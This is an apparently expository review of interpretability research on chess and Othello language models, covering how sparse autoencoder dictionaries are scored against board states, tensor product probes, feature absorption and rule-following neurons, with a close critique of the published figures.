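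A coverage of 1 means that every property has a feature of its own. The bottom of the scale is less obvious, because a useless feature doesn't score 0. Suppose a feature is always on. Its recall is 1 and its precision is $p$, the share of positions in which the property holds, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Always predicting that a property is present gives an F1 score close to zero for a rare property, such as a black queen on h7, but 0.52 for one that is true in 35% of positions. Interpreting a middling coverage score therefore requires a baseline, which differs between properties.

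### Board reconstruction: what the features say together

Reconstruction begins with labelled training games. For every feature, the team listed all the properties that it indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. Many features have an empty list and some have several entries. Then, on games kept aside for testing, they declared a property true whenever at least one of its listed features was on:

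$$P_g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for some feature } i \text{ listed for } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This produces a predicted board, which is compared with the real one. If 20 pieces count towards the score and the rule places 18, 17 of them correctly, precision is 17/18, recall is 17/20 and the F1 score is about 0.89. The reconstruction score is the average F1 score over all test positions, using the best cut-off.

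In a companion blog post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, the paper's first author examines chess feature 172. When the feature is active, there is a white knight on f3 98% of the time, rising to 100% above 20% of the feature's maximum strength. There is also a black bishop on g4 79% of the time, rising to 98% above half strength. The feature is listed for the knight alone at the lower cut-off and for both pieces at the higher one. It doesn't reliably indicate a black pawn on any square. The feature could represent a pin, since a bishop on g4 often pins a knight on f3 to the queen, or an opening, as one reader of the post wondered. Chess players know both kinds of pattern, but neither is on the list of properties.

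The first author argues for accepting such features by analogy with chess experts, who remember realistic positions far better than random arrangements of pieces. This suggests that experts store familiar groups of pieces, and a network might do the same. A dictionary that described the network correctly would then fail a test that requires one feature per occupied square.

Coverage and reconstruction can give very different scores for the same dictionary. The knight feature above is correct on 96 of its 100 firings, but there are 400 true cases, so its F1 score is 0.38. Suppose the dictionary has four such features, each firing on a different 100 positions, perhaps because each requires a different arrangement of nearby pawns. Together they fire on 400 positions and are right on 384, so their combined precision and recall are both 0.96. The reconstruction rule then finds the knight in 384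 of the 400 cases, but the coverage score for this property is still 0.38 because it uses only the best single feature.

The reconstruction score has weaknesses too. Features that are each 95% precise can be less precise in combination. If ten features fire on the same 95 true cases and each adds 5 different false ones, the combined rule is right 95 times and wrong 50 times, for a precision of 0.66. A dictionary can also score well with features that nobody would call concepts. If it had one feature for every board in the training games, it would have perfect precision for every piece on those boards. Testing on new games guards against such memorization, since these features would rarely fire again, but narrow features that recur often enough would still pass. The team therefore wants a good dictionary to do well on both scores.

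### The best dictionaries, the probes and an untrained network

These are the best results for piece placement in each game:

| Game and score | SAE, network with random weights | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

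The random-weights column is a control, for which the team trained SAEs on the activations of a network with the same shape but random, untrained weights. Such a network still passes along information about the moves in its input, but it has learned nothing about chess or Othello. Its dictionaries could hardly reconstruct any board, so the high reconstruction scores on the trained networks can't come from the scoring method alone, or from what can be read directly from the move list. The probe also did much worse on the random chess network, scoring 0.26 for piece placement, against 0.98 on the trained one.

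In both games the reconstruction score is far above the coverage score. Karvonen and colleagues explain this with features for combinations such as "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3". Such a feature is precise about both pieces but misses most positions that contain only one of them. This explanation fits the hand-inspected features and the arithmetic above. The scores don't show how many features combine to rebuild a typical board, or whether a person would find most of them meaningful. According to the blog post, nobody had measured how interpretable the high-precision features are.

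The table also gives the best value of each score over several hundred dictionaries. The best coverage and the best reconstruction may come from different dictionaries, and an ordinary dictionary from the same collection does worse. These best values show what the method can achieve, but they are a poor guide to what to expect from a single SAE, particularly in a language model, where there is no ground truth for choosing the best dictionary.

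The team infers that SAEs don't capture everything the networks represent, because they score lower than the probes. For chess, where the scores are 0.85 and 0.98, this is probably partly right. But the reconstruction rule also discards information. It ignores a feature that is right 90% of the time, and it treats each feature as on or off, though its strength may carry more information. Two features that are each ambiguous could together determine what is on a square, as happens when one number stores two concepts, but the rule would use neither. The team also warns that another way of recovering boards might give qualitatively different results. So the score of 0.85 is best read as a lower limit on the board information in the features.

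The blog post adds a baseline, run after the paper was submitted, that applies the same two scores to MLP neuron activations with no dictionary. The neurons did surprisingly well, especially in Othello, although the SAEs reconstructed the boards better. Some of the board state can therefore be read from single neurons, and part of a dictionary's score in Othello may reflect structure already present in the network's neurons.

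### Strategy concepts in chess

The strategy concepts are closer to what one would like to learn from a chess program, and results on them vary widely. The table gives F1-based scores for probes, the best SAEs on the trained network and the best SAEs on the random network.

| Concept (player to move) | Probe | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | Reconstruction, trained | Reconstruction, random |
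|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Can capture *en passant* | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Squares threatened by the opponent | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Legal destination squares | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
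| A pin is on the board | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

*En passant* is the clearest success. One unlabelled feature in the trained network's dictionary matches it with an F1 score of 0.90, although the capture is rare and depends on the last move and on where the player's own pawns stand. The random network's features do not detect it. The perfect score for check is less impressive, because chess notation normally marks a checking move with a "+", and a feature can detect that character without any information about the board.

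The queen row shows why the control matters, since coverage is 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on an untrained one. Most positions in the data presumably have a queen for the player to move, and the move number helps predict the rest. The team notes the same effect for castling rights, where the notation "0-0" reveals the answer. For "can give check", coverage is 0.54 on the trained network and 0.52 on the untrained one. A feature that was always on would also score 0.52 if the property held in 35% of positions. Reconstruction, which requires 95% precision, separates the two networks better (0.27 trained, 0.03 untrained).

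"Can give check" is also the most telling failure. A linear probe reads it with a score of 0.93, so the network represents it linearly, but the dictionary fails to capture it on either score. Forks and pins are harder to judge. The probes reach only 0.68 and 0.67, so the network may store these facts nonlinearly or hardly at all, which would leave little for a dictionary to find. The paper's example of a pin feature suggests another reason for the low scores. That feature recognizes moves that end a diagonal check by creating a pin, anywhere on the board. This concept makes sense to a player, but it is much narrower than "there is a pin on the board", so the feature's recall on that property is bound to be low.

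The strategy rows come from an appendix table that also lists piece placement. For piece placement in the trained chess network, the reconstruction score is 0.67 and coverage is 0.41 in the appendix, but 0.85 and 0.48 in the main table. The random-network figures are the same in both tables. The appendix may draw on a smaller or different set of dictionaries, in which case the best achievable strategy scores could be somewhat higher than those above.

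### What the usual metrics missed

Before this work, people mostly compared dictionaries by L0 and by loss recovered. Loss recovered measures how well the network still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's normal prediction loss, $H_*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. Both metrics work without labels, so they can also be used on language models, but neither depends on what the features mean.

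The team trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features and expected the larger ones to be better because they have more capacity. The two sizes did equally well on the usual metrics, L0 and loss recovered, but the larger dictionaries were clearly better on coverage and reconstruction.

This supports the board scores only if the larger dictionaries really are better, and using that expectation to confirm the scores is somewhat circular. Coverage uses the best-matching feature for each property, so doubling the number of features can raise the score even if the typical feature is no clearer. Reconstruction is less affected by this because it tests the features on new games, where imprecise features don't raise the score. A rise in both scores is therefore better evidence than a rise in coverage alone.

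The board scores also helped in comparing training methods. A standard SAE's penalty grows in proportion to each feature's strength, so training tends to report strengths that are too small, an effect known as shrinkage. A gated SAE avoids this by deciding separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is, at a cost of 50% more computation per pass. The paper's own proposal, p-annealing, replaces the penalty with

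$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^p$$

and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. At $p = 1$, a strength of 4 costs four times as much as a strength of 1. At $p = 0.2$, it costs only 1.32 times as much, so the penalty comes close to counting active features. Starting with a low $p$ tended to leave training stuck at a poor solution in early trials, which is why the method lowers it gradually.

Standard SAEs trained with p-annealing reached about the same coverage as gated SAEs, although the gated ones recovered more of the loss in some cases. Shrinkage hardly affects coverage or reconstruction, because both metrics define "on" relative to a feature's own maximum activation. If training halves all of a feature's activations, the same positions still pass the cut-off. P-annealing therefore seems to improve the board scores by changing which features training selects.

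Coverage and reconstruction sometimes agree with the older metrics. Both were highest near the bend in the trade-off curve between L0 and loss recovered, beyond which more active features barely improve loss recovered. Researchers already tended to pick dictionaries from that region, and the team also found the clearest features there when inspecting them by hand. The older metrics can therefore help locate a good range of sparsity, but they don't show differences in quality within that range.

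### Eight kinds of dictionary at one sparsity

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used the released scoring code to compare eight types of SAE, each with 8,192 features, on the Othello network trained on random games. Five were dictionaries from the 2024 collection: the standard and gated types, each with and without p-annealing, and TopK, which has no penalty. The three new ones were BatchTopK, a relative of TopK, and two types that switch features on according to how close the activation lies to learned prototypes.

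At their default settings, the eight SAE types differed in sparsity, with L0 from about 33 to 1,808, so a comparison would confuse the type of SAE with how many features it uses. The team therefore found the best configuration of each type on a mix of coverage, reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained. They averaged the L0 values of those eight configurations to get a target of about 219, then chose the dictionary of each type closest to it. The chosen dictionaries have L0 values from 184 to 260.

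Even at similar sparsity, reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The 2024 figure of 0.95 therefore applies to well-chosen dictionaries. Another SAE of the same size on the same network, with about as many active features, can leave half the board unrecovered. Some of the spread may come from the comparison's setup. The team picked dictionaries by sparsity, so the chosen one may not be the best of its type, and the older SAEs were trained on raw activations while the new ones were trained on rescaled ones.

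An L0 of 219 is also a lot of features for an Othello board. The board holds about 34 discs on average over a 60-move game, so the dictionaries use around six active features per disc. Some of these features surely describe other things, such as the last move or the legal replies. But someone trying to understand a position from its active features has much more to read than someone looking at the board.

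Cao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether activations show that a move has broken the rules. They distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves onto empty squares that trap no discs, and moves that would have been legal for the opponent. Earlier tests found that the network's top prediction is almost never illegal. When it plays whole games by sampling from its predictions, however, the small chance of an illegal move on each turn adds up, and 885 of 1,000 such games were legal throughout.

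To test detection, the team took computer-generated games of random legal moves and replaced one move, somewhere between move 10 and move 34, with an illegal one. A linear probe trained with labels told illegal moves from legal ones with an AUROC of 0.94. They then built a detector without such labels. It measures the step length, the distance between the activations at consecutive moves,

$$d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_2,$$

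and compares it with the usual step length at the same point in legal games. The score is high when the steps from the suspect move onwards are unusually short compared with the four steps before it. On raw activations this reached an AUROC of 0.68, and it did best (about 0.76) on moves that trap nothing. A plausible reason is that a move that flips no discs gives the network less of the board to update. On occupied squares the detector managed only about 0.60.

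The same calculation can use a dictionary's feature strengths instead of the activation. Several of the eight dictionaries then beat the raw activations, which scored 0.68. The gated SAE reached about 0.75, a real gain, though it is the best of eight attempts and well below the probe. The gain has little to do with whether the features are interpretable. The detector uses one distance computed over all 8,192 strengths, so a dictionary of unreadable features could give the same improvement. A better test of interpretability would be to find one or a few features that fire on illegal moves and check them against the rules, as coverage does.

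### A possible ceiling on Othello coverage

While describing the released scoring code, Cao and colleagues mention a detail that changes how one reads the Othello results. The code allots three properties to each square (mine, theirs and empty), or 192 in all. It masks the empty ones, so they always contribute zero, but still divides the total by 192. Even a perfect dictionary could then score no more than

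$$\frac{128}{192} \approx 0.667.$$

They left their own figures uncorrected to keep them comparable with those from 2024, and they say their coverage values level off near 0.5 because of the ceiling. The ceiling explains only part of this, since 0.5 is well below 0.667.

It is less certain that the ceiling applies to the published 0.52. The 2024 paper defines 128 properties for Othello and divides by the number of properties, which would leave no ceiling. The blog post says that the scores ignore empty squares, which fits the masking but doesn't settle which divisor was used. The probe's score of 0.99 can't have come from a calculation with a ceiling of 0.667. Either the team scored the probes differently from the SAEs, or the published table came from a calculation without this fault.

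The random-network control offers a rough check on the divisor. Over a 60-move game, about 53% of squares are occupied on average. If the discs divide about equally between the players, a typical "mine" or "theirs" property holds in 26.5% of positions. A feature that is always on would score $2 \times 0.265 / 1.265$, or about 0.42, on such a property, and slightly less on average because some squares fill much earlier than others. One such feature in the dictionary would raise coverage to nearly 0.42 if the divisor were 128, or to about 0.28 if it were 192. The published figure for the random network is 0.27, which points towards a divisor of 192 and therefore towards the ceiling, provided that at least one of the dictionaries trained on that network contained a feature that was nearly always on. The paper doesn't report whether one did, although such a feature could produce the score of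 0.52 for "can give check" on the random chess network.

If the ceiling does apply, the Othello coverage of 0.52 corresponds to $0.52 / 0.667 \approx 0.78$, and the random-network figure of 0.27 to about 0.41. Reconstruction would stay at 0.95, because leaving empty squares out of an F1 score doesn't lower it. The gap between single features and combined ones in Othello would therefore shrink from 0.43 to 0.17, and most squares would have a feature that matches one player's disc fairly well. Othello coverage would also be well above chess coverage, even if the chess score had an equivalent fault. One empty class among thirteen would put the chess ceiling at 768/832, or 0.92, and correcting for it would raise coverage only from 0.48 to 0.52.

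## Othello-GPT: directions built from squares and colours

Dictionaries trained on Othello-GPT were much better at reconstructing whole boards than at giving each board fact its own feature. Part of the reason may be that the facts overlap. A linear probe reads the board through 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, and these directions may share components. For example, all the directions for C3 could have a component in common, as could all the directions for "mine". A dictionary could include all 192 directions and still not show how they are related.

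### Binding a state to a square

Adding vectors together is a good way to store a set of things, but it doesn't record which thing goes with which. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) note in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that the sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other. Similarly, if a network represented a board by adding up vectors for "C3", "C4", "mine" and "theirs", the total wouldn't show which of the two squares holds the opponent's disc.

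Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, solve this by multiplying. Every square $s$ has a vector $r_s$, and every state (mine, theirs or empty) has a vector $f_c$. To put a state on a square, one multiplies each number in the square's vector by each number in the state's vector and arranges the products in a small table. The board is the sum of these tables,

$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^\top ,$$

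where $y(s)$ is the state of square $s$. To read a square, one computes a score for each state,

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c ,$$

and takes the state with the highest score.

Two squares are enough to see it work. Let C3 have the vector $(1,0)$ and C4 the vector $(0,1)$. Let "mine" be $(1,1)$, "theirs" $(1,-1)$ and "empty" $(-2,0)$, so that the first number separates occupied squares from empty ones and the second separates the two players. With my disc on C3 and an enemy disc on C4,

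$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the discs swaps the rows, so the two boards no longer look alike. Reading C3 selects the first row, which gives scores of 2 for "mine", 0 for "theirs" and −2 for "empty". Reading C4 selects the second row, which gives 0, 2 and −2.

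The square vectors don't have to be perpendicular. If C4 has the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the scores for C3 become 2.0 for "mine", 1.2 for "theirs" and −3.2 for "empty". The right answer still scores highest, but its lead shrinks from 2 to 0.8. This kind of code can therefore hold more squares than its square vectors have dimensions, but the squares then interfere with each other, as in superposition.

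### A probe with shared parts

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe of this form on Othello-GPT. The probe learns a vector for each of the 64 squares, a vector for each of the three states (which they call colours, although one is "empty") and a linear map $M$ that turns the network's 512 activations into the matrix $B$. It is trained with labels, like the "mine, theirs, empty" probes of Nanda and colleagues.

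The square vectors had 52 numbers each and the state vectors had two. On activations from layer 7 of 8, the probe was 99% accurate, the same as the linear probes. It was less accurate with only one number per state vector, so the square vectors alone could not explain its accuracy. To check whether any compression would do as well, the team also applied truncated singular value decomposition to the table of 192 linear probe directions, keeping only its $k$ strongest components.

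| Probe | Numbers to learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 192 separate directions | 98,304 | 99% |
| Tensor product, 52 numbers per square | 56,582 | 99% |
| Linear, compressed to 80 components | about the same as the tensor product probe | 85% |
| Linear, compressed to 120 components | about 1.5 times the tensor product probe | 99% |

The team concludes that the tensor product probe found structure beyond the fact that the directions occupy a small space. This is probably right, but the table makes the probe look better than it should in two ways.

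Most of the reduction from the linear probes' 98,304 numbers to 56,582 comes from needing only two directions per square instead of three, not from squares sharing anything. Adding the same amount to all three scores for a square leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so two directions are enough. Lee and colleagues use this fact to explain why the state vectors need only two numbers. By the same reasoning, a linear probe could use 128 directions, or 65,536 numbers, which accounts for almost four-fifths of the reduction.

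The linear probe compressed to equal size also kept only 80 dimensions of the activation, while the tensor product probe reads 104, one for each entry of its 52 by 2 matrix $B$. The compression preserves the probe's weights as closely as possible, but not necessarily its accuracy. A linear probe trained from the start under a limit of 104 dimensions would be a closer comparison.

When the square vectors have 64 numbers, each square can have its own dimension, so the structure disappears and $M$ is just the linear probes rearranged. Lee and colleagues point this out and demonstrate it in a variant that describes each square by a row vector and a column vector. With eight numbers in each vector, the row vectors were almost exactly perpendicular, so they worked as labels for the eight rows. The compressed cases, in which squares have to share dimensions, are more interesting.

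Even then the board stays linearly readable. After training, $r_s$ and $f_c$ are fixed, so every score is a weighted sum of the 512 activations, with weights

$$\tilde w_{s,c} = M^\top \mathrm{vec}(r_s f_c^\top),$$

where vec writes a table out as one long list. These weights closely matched the directions of linear probes that the team had trained separately. The match was nearly perfect with 64 numbers per square and still high with 56. The factored description therefore adds nothing to what can be read from the network. It adds the relations between the readings, such as the fact that "C3 is mine" and "C3 is theirs" concern one square, while "C3 is mine" and "D6 is mine" concern one state.

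The team also edited the board in 1,000 held-out games. They switched the owner of an occupied square or emptied it by replacing one product $r_s f_{\text{old}}^\top$ in $B$ with $r_s f_{\text{new}}^\top$. They found the smallest activation change that would produce this edit to $B$, added a multiple of it at every layer, and counted errors in the predicted moves as in the earlier interventions. The average number of errors was close to zero, even when they edited several squares at once. They tried ten strengths for every test position, so the result shows that a working strength exists, but is weaker evidence that one is easy to pick. Edits along the plain linear directions worked equally well, so this test doesn't favour the factored account over the flat one.

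Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or that it keeps squares and colours in separate subspaces, and they leave the network's mechanisms to later work. Their probe also requires knowing in advance that a board consists of squares and colours. This is easy in Othello, but the equivalent knowledge may be impossible to get for a language model.

### How much of the board's shape comes from the network

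The probe never receives the layout of the board, yet after training, its 64 square vectors tended to be similar for neighbouring squares. For each square, the team looked up as many nearest vectors as the square has neighbours on the board, counting diagonals. About 60% of these vectors belonged to true neighbours, compared with roughly 10% for random picks.

They also sorted all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart the squares are. They then used $R^2$, the share of variation explained, to measure how well these two distances predict the similarity of a pair's vectors.

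| What the probe was trained on | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real boards, encoded with random vectors | 0.24 |
| Othello-GPT on boards with randomly coloured squares | 0.03 |

The middle row is the most important baseline. The team gave each of the 192 square-and-state combinations a random vector and encoded a board as the sum of 64 of them, so the encoding had no geometry. The compressed probe still reached an $R^2$ of 0.24, presumably because nearby squares tend to hold related discs and the probe uses that. We can credit the remaining difference of 0.30 to the network.

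The credit needs a further qualification because tensor product factorizations aren't unique. As the paper's appendix explains, one can transform all the square vectors and undo the change inside $M$ without changing any scores. Such a transformation can change the angles between square vectors, so their geometry depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions training reached. The baselines partly reduce this concern, since their training allowed the same transformations but produced less board-like vectors.

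### What a flat list leaves out

Wattenberg and Viégas work out, for a simple code, what a dictionary should find if a network builds its directions out of parts. Suppose an activation stores an ordered pair as $z = x + Ay$, where $x$ and $y$ each contain a few concepts from the same set of $m$, and the matrix $A$ marks the second place. A good dictionary method applied to $z$ will return $2m$ directions, $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and $Av_1, \dots, Av_m$, so each concept appears twice, once for each place. They call the duplicates echo features.

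An Othello board has 64 squares, so a perfect dictionary of single-square features would contain 64 versions of "mine", one for each square. This repetition is easy to handle in Othello because a person can sort the features by square. Nobody has an equivalent list for a language model, so the same concept could appear as many features that seem unrelated.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that echoes could also make a model harder to steer, though they present this as a possibility and not a finding. In their example, a layer copies information about the previous word into the current word's activation. A toxicity probe trained at the current word might pick up this copy because the copy predicts toxicity well, even though the next word depends mostly on the original. Subtracting the probe's direction would then have little effect on the next word.

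Lee and colleagues end by asking whether some of the features that SAEs recover are products of this kind and, if so, how anyone would interpret them. The Othello directions show why this is hard to answer from an SAE's dictionary. An SAE can only add its features together, so it can't store "C3" and "mine" as separate features and multiply them. The most detailed dictionary it can learn has a feature for every combination of square and state.

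### Sixty-four facts at once

Sparse dictionaries suit activations in which few concepts are active at a time and the concepts outnumber the dimensions. Othello's board state has neither property. In every position, 64 of the 192 statements about the board are true, and 192 directions fit into 512 dimensions without overlapping. If two directions per square are enough, the board needs only 128 dimensions, a quarter of the 512.

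For comparison, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that language-model SAEs had the cleanest features for a word's first letter when 25 to 100 features were active. These SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features, so well under 1% were active.

A dictionary can reduce the load by treating "empty" as the default. If $w_{s,c}$ is the direction for state $c$ on square $s$, the board's part of the activation is

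$$\sum_s w_{s,y(s)} = \sum_s w_{s,\text{empty}} + \sum_{s\ \text{occupied}} \big(w_{s,y(s)} - w_{s,\text{empty}}\big).$$

The first sum is the same in every position, so the decoder's fixed offset can supply it. That leaves 128 possible features, one of which is active for each disc on the board. About 34 are active on average over a 60-move game, but the number grows from about five after the first move to more than 60 at the end. A dictionary that always keeps the same number of features active will therefore fit some stages of the game badly.

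If the limit is too low, minimising reconstruction error is enough by itself to make features mix concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for two perpendicular concepts and an SAE with two features, of which only one may fire at a time. If both features are pure and both concepts are present, the SAE reconstructs one concept and misses the other entirely. Tilting the second feature's direction towards the first concept by a small angle $\varepsilon$ lowers the squared error in this case from 1 to about $1 - 2\varepsilon$. When the second concept is present alone, the tilt raises the error from 0 to about $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, as long as the two concepts sometimes occur together. The paper also finds that setting L0 too high leads to mixed features, and that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

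This is unlikely to be the main problem with the better Othello dictionaries. The eight that Cao and colleagues compared had far more features active than are needed to describe the board. But nobody knows how much else the network stores, so the right number could be even higher.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes how an SAE with fewer features than concepts can also mix concepts that tend to occur together. In one toy case, the second concept was present 20% of the time when the first was, and 10% of the time otherwise. A narrow SAE mixed the two when its sparsity penalty was weak, but kept them apart when the penalty was 100 times as strong. An SAE with enough features for both learned them correctly even without the stronger penalty. Othello dictionaries have between 1,024 and 8,192 features for 192 board facts, so they aren't narrow in this sense, at least for representing the board.

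### Why merging is cheaper

The sparsity penalty favours merging even when a dictionary has plenty of spare features. In the earlier example of C3 and C4, two separate features had a penalty of 2 and one merged feature had a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$. The same reasoning applies to any number of squares. The sum of $k$ perpendicular unit directions has length $\sqrt{k}$, so one merged feature reconstructs it with a penalty of $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$.

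Applying this to the whole board makes a range of dictionaries possible. Each divides the 64 squares into groups of $k$ and has a separate feature for every possible filling of each group. The figures in the table are calculated, not measured, assuming that all 192 directions are perpendicular with length one, and that the three states are equally likely and independent from square to square.

| Squares per feature | Features needed | Active at once | Sparsity penalty | Best F1 of one feature for one square's state |
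|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 64 | 64.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 288 | 32 | 45.3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 16 | 32.0 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 52,488 | 8 | 22.6 | under 0.01 |

Every dictionary in the table reconstructs the activation exactly. Every feature has perfect precision for each square it covers, so all four dictionaries would score 1.00 on board reconstruction, but coverage would fall almost to nothing. A dictionary of 4,096 features is large enough to include groups of four, and the penalty favours them over single squares by a factor of two.

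Real dictionaries don't go nearly that far. The best Othello coverage was 0.52, or about 0.78 if the suspected scoring fault applies, so many squares have a fairly good feature. At the end of p-annealing, the penalty is still 2 for two separate features but only 1.07 for a merged one, so the incentive to merge is stronger than under the ordinary penalty. Yet p-annealing raised coverage, which the arithmetic would not have predicted. The calculation shows which way the penalty pushes, but where training stops also depends on the starting point, the layer and which boards are common.

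People raised this concern about language models early on. A forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, describes an SAE with only three features and three concepts to represent. Two of the concepts are frequent and often occur together, and the third is rare. The SAE may use its features for "first alone", "second alone" and "both", and never represent the third. Adding more features may not help if the two frequent concepts occur together in varying proportions, because the SAE may use the new features for further mixtures of those two. One reader built a toy network in which the SAE learned no single concept. The post proposes a penalty on features that point in similar directions. A first trial on a small language model lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, but it didn't show whether the features had become any purer.

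### Absorption, and lists that are not unique

The best-documented form of merging, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, occurs when one concept implies another. Their example is the word "short", which always starts with S. An SAE could activate two features for it, "starts with S" and "short". Instead, it reduces the sparsity penalty by adding the S direction to the "short" feature and switching off "starts with S" for that word.

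They prove that this lowers the loss with a family of SAEs that absorb to a degree $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Let $f_1$ be the general concept and $f_2$ the specific one, perpendicular and of length one. The first feature is read along $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and written along $f_1$. The second is read along $f_2$ and written along $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both concepts are present, the strengths are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

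$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 ,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The penalty is $2 - \delta$, so it falls from 2 to 1 as absorption becomes complete. It reaches 1, and not $\sqrt{2}$, because the proof lets the second written direction grow longer than one. Under the usual rule of unit length, the saving is smaller but still there.

In a toy network with four perpendicular concepts, an SAE with four features recovered every concept perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, absorption appeared. The researchers then tested hundreds of language-model SAEs on the first letters of words and found absorption in every one, with more in wider and sparser dictionaries. One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not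 fire on "short", but a feature specific to that word did. Removing the S component from this second feature took away its effect on the model's spelling of the word, so the S information had moved into that feature.

Othello has many implications of this kind. A feature for a legal diagonal move, with an opponent's disc next to the target square and the player's own disc beyond it, implies that both discs are present. A dictionary could represent the two discs as part of the pattern feature and leave the single-square features inactive whenever the pattern is present. Coverage would then fall while reconstruction stayed high. This is a prediction from the theory, but it matches the gap between the two scores.

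If several dictionaries describe the same activations equally well, none of them is the single correct list of the network's concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) test this idea on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be broken down further. In their example, objects come in three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary learns six features, one for each colour and shape, and uses two per object. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", and use one per object.

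To test whether a dictionary was complete, they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, using dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 features. Some of the moved features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked some information, while others duplicated what it already had. To test whether features can be broken down, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

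In the coloured-shapes example, one object has one colour and one shape, so adding "blue" to "square" describes it fully, and six features are enough. An Othello board, however, has 64 pairings of square and colour at once, and adding up separate features for colours and board squares would not show which colour is on which square. Even the smallest useful dictionary for Othello therefore consists of products of a square and a colour. Splitting these features further requires abandoning the additive form of an SAE, and the resulting factors aren't unique, as the appendix on tensor products shows.

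### Neurons that follow rules

Other work has examined the neurons that compute with the network's representation of the board and found many that a person can interpret without a dictionary.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, argues that the network works out the board from many separate rules of thumb, each about a small region. The team traced one rule through the first two layers. Roughly, if a disc has just landed on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It is sometimes wrong because it also fires when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers correct these errors. The team can't rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

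The clearest neurons detect patterns of discs that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each square. The team treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and compared it with groups of patterns that all allow the same move. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons matched such a group with an F1 above 0.99. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. With a looser cut-off of 0.9 and all neurons included, coverage rose to 90.6%.

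Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by only 0.03%. In layer 7, switching off a pattern neuron raised its move's probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress legal moves. The team suggests they help even out the probabilities, because the network learned from random games in which every legal move is equally likely. A label such as "a move to G1 is legal" would fit both kinds of neuron, although their effects are opposite.

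Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For every neuron they trained a decision tree, which predicts the activation through a short series of yes-or-no questions drawn from 320 facts: the 192 square states relative to the player to move, which square was played last, and which discs have just flipped. The branches that end in a high activation give a logical formula: alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and". One alternative might be "C0 is blank and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal.

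In layer 5, decision trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variance in 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Two simpler methods, a sparse linear fit and an older rule-learning program, did worse. Replacing the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees kept the network's legal-move accuracy high, while replacing them with their average values reduced it sharply, with the largest drops in layers 5 and 6.

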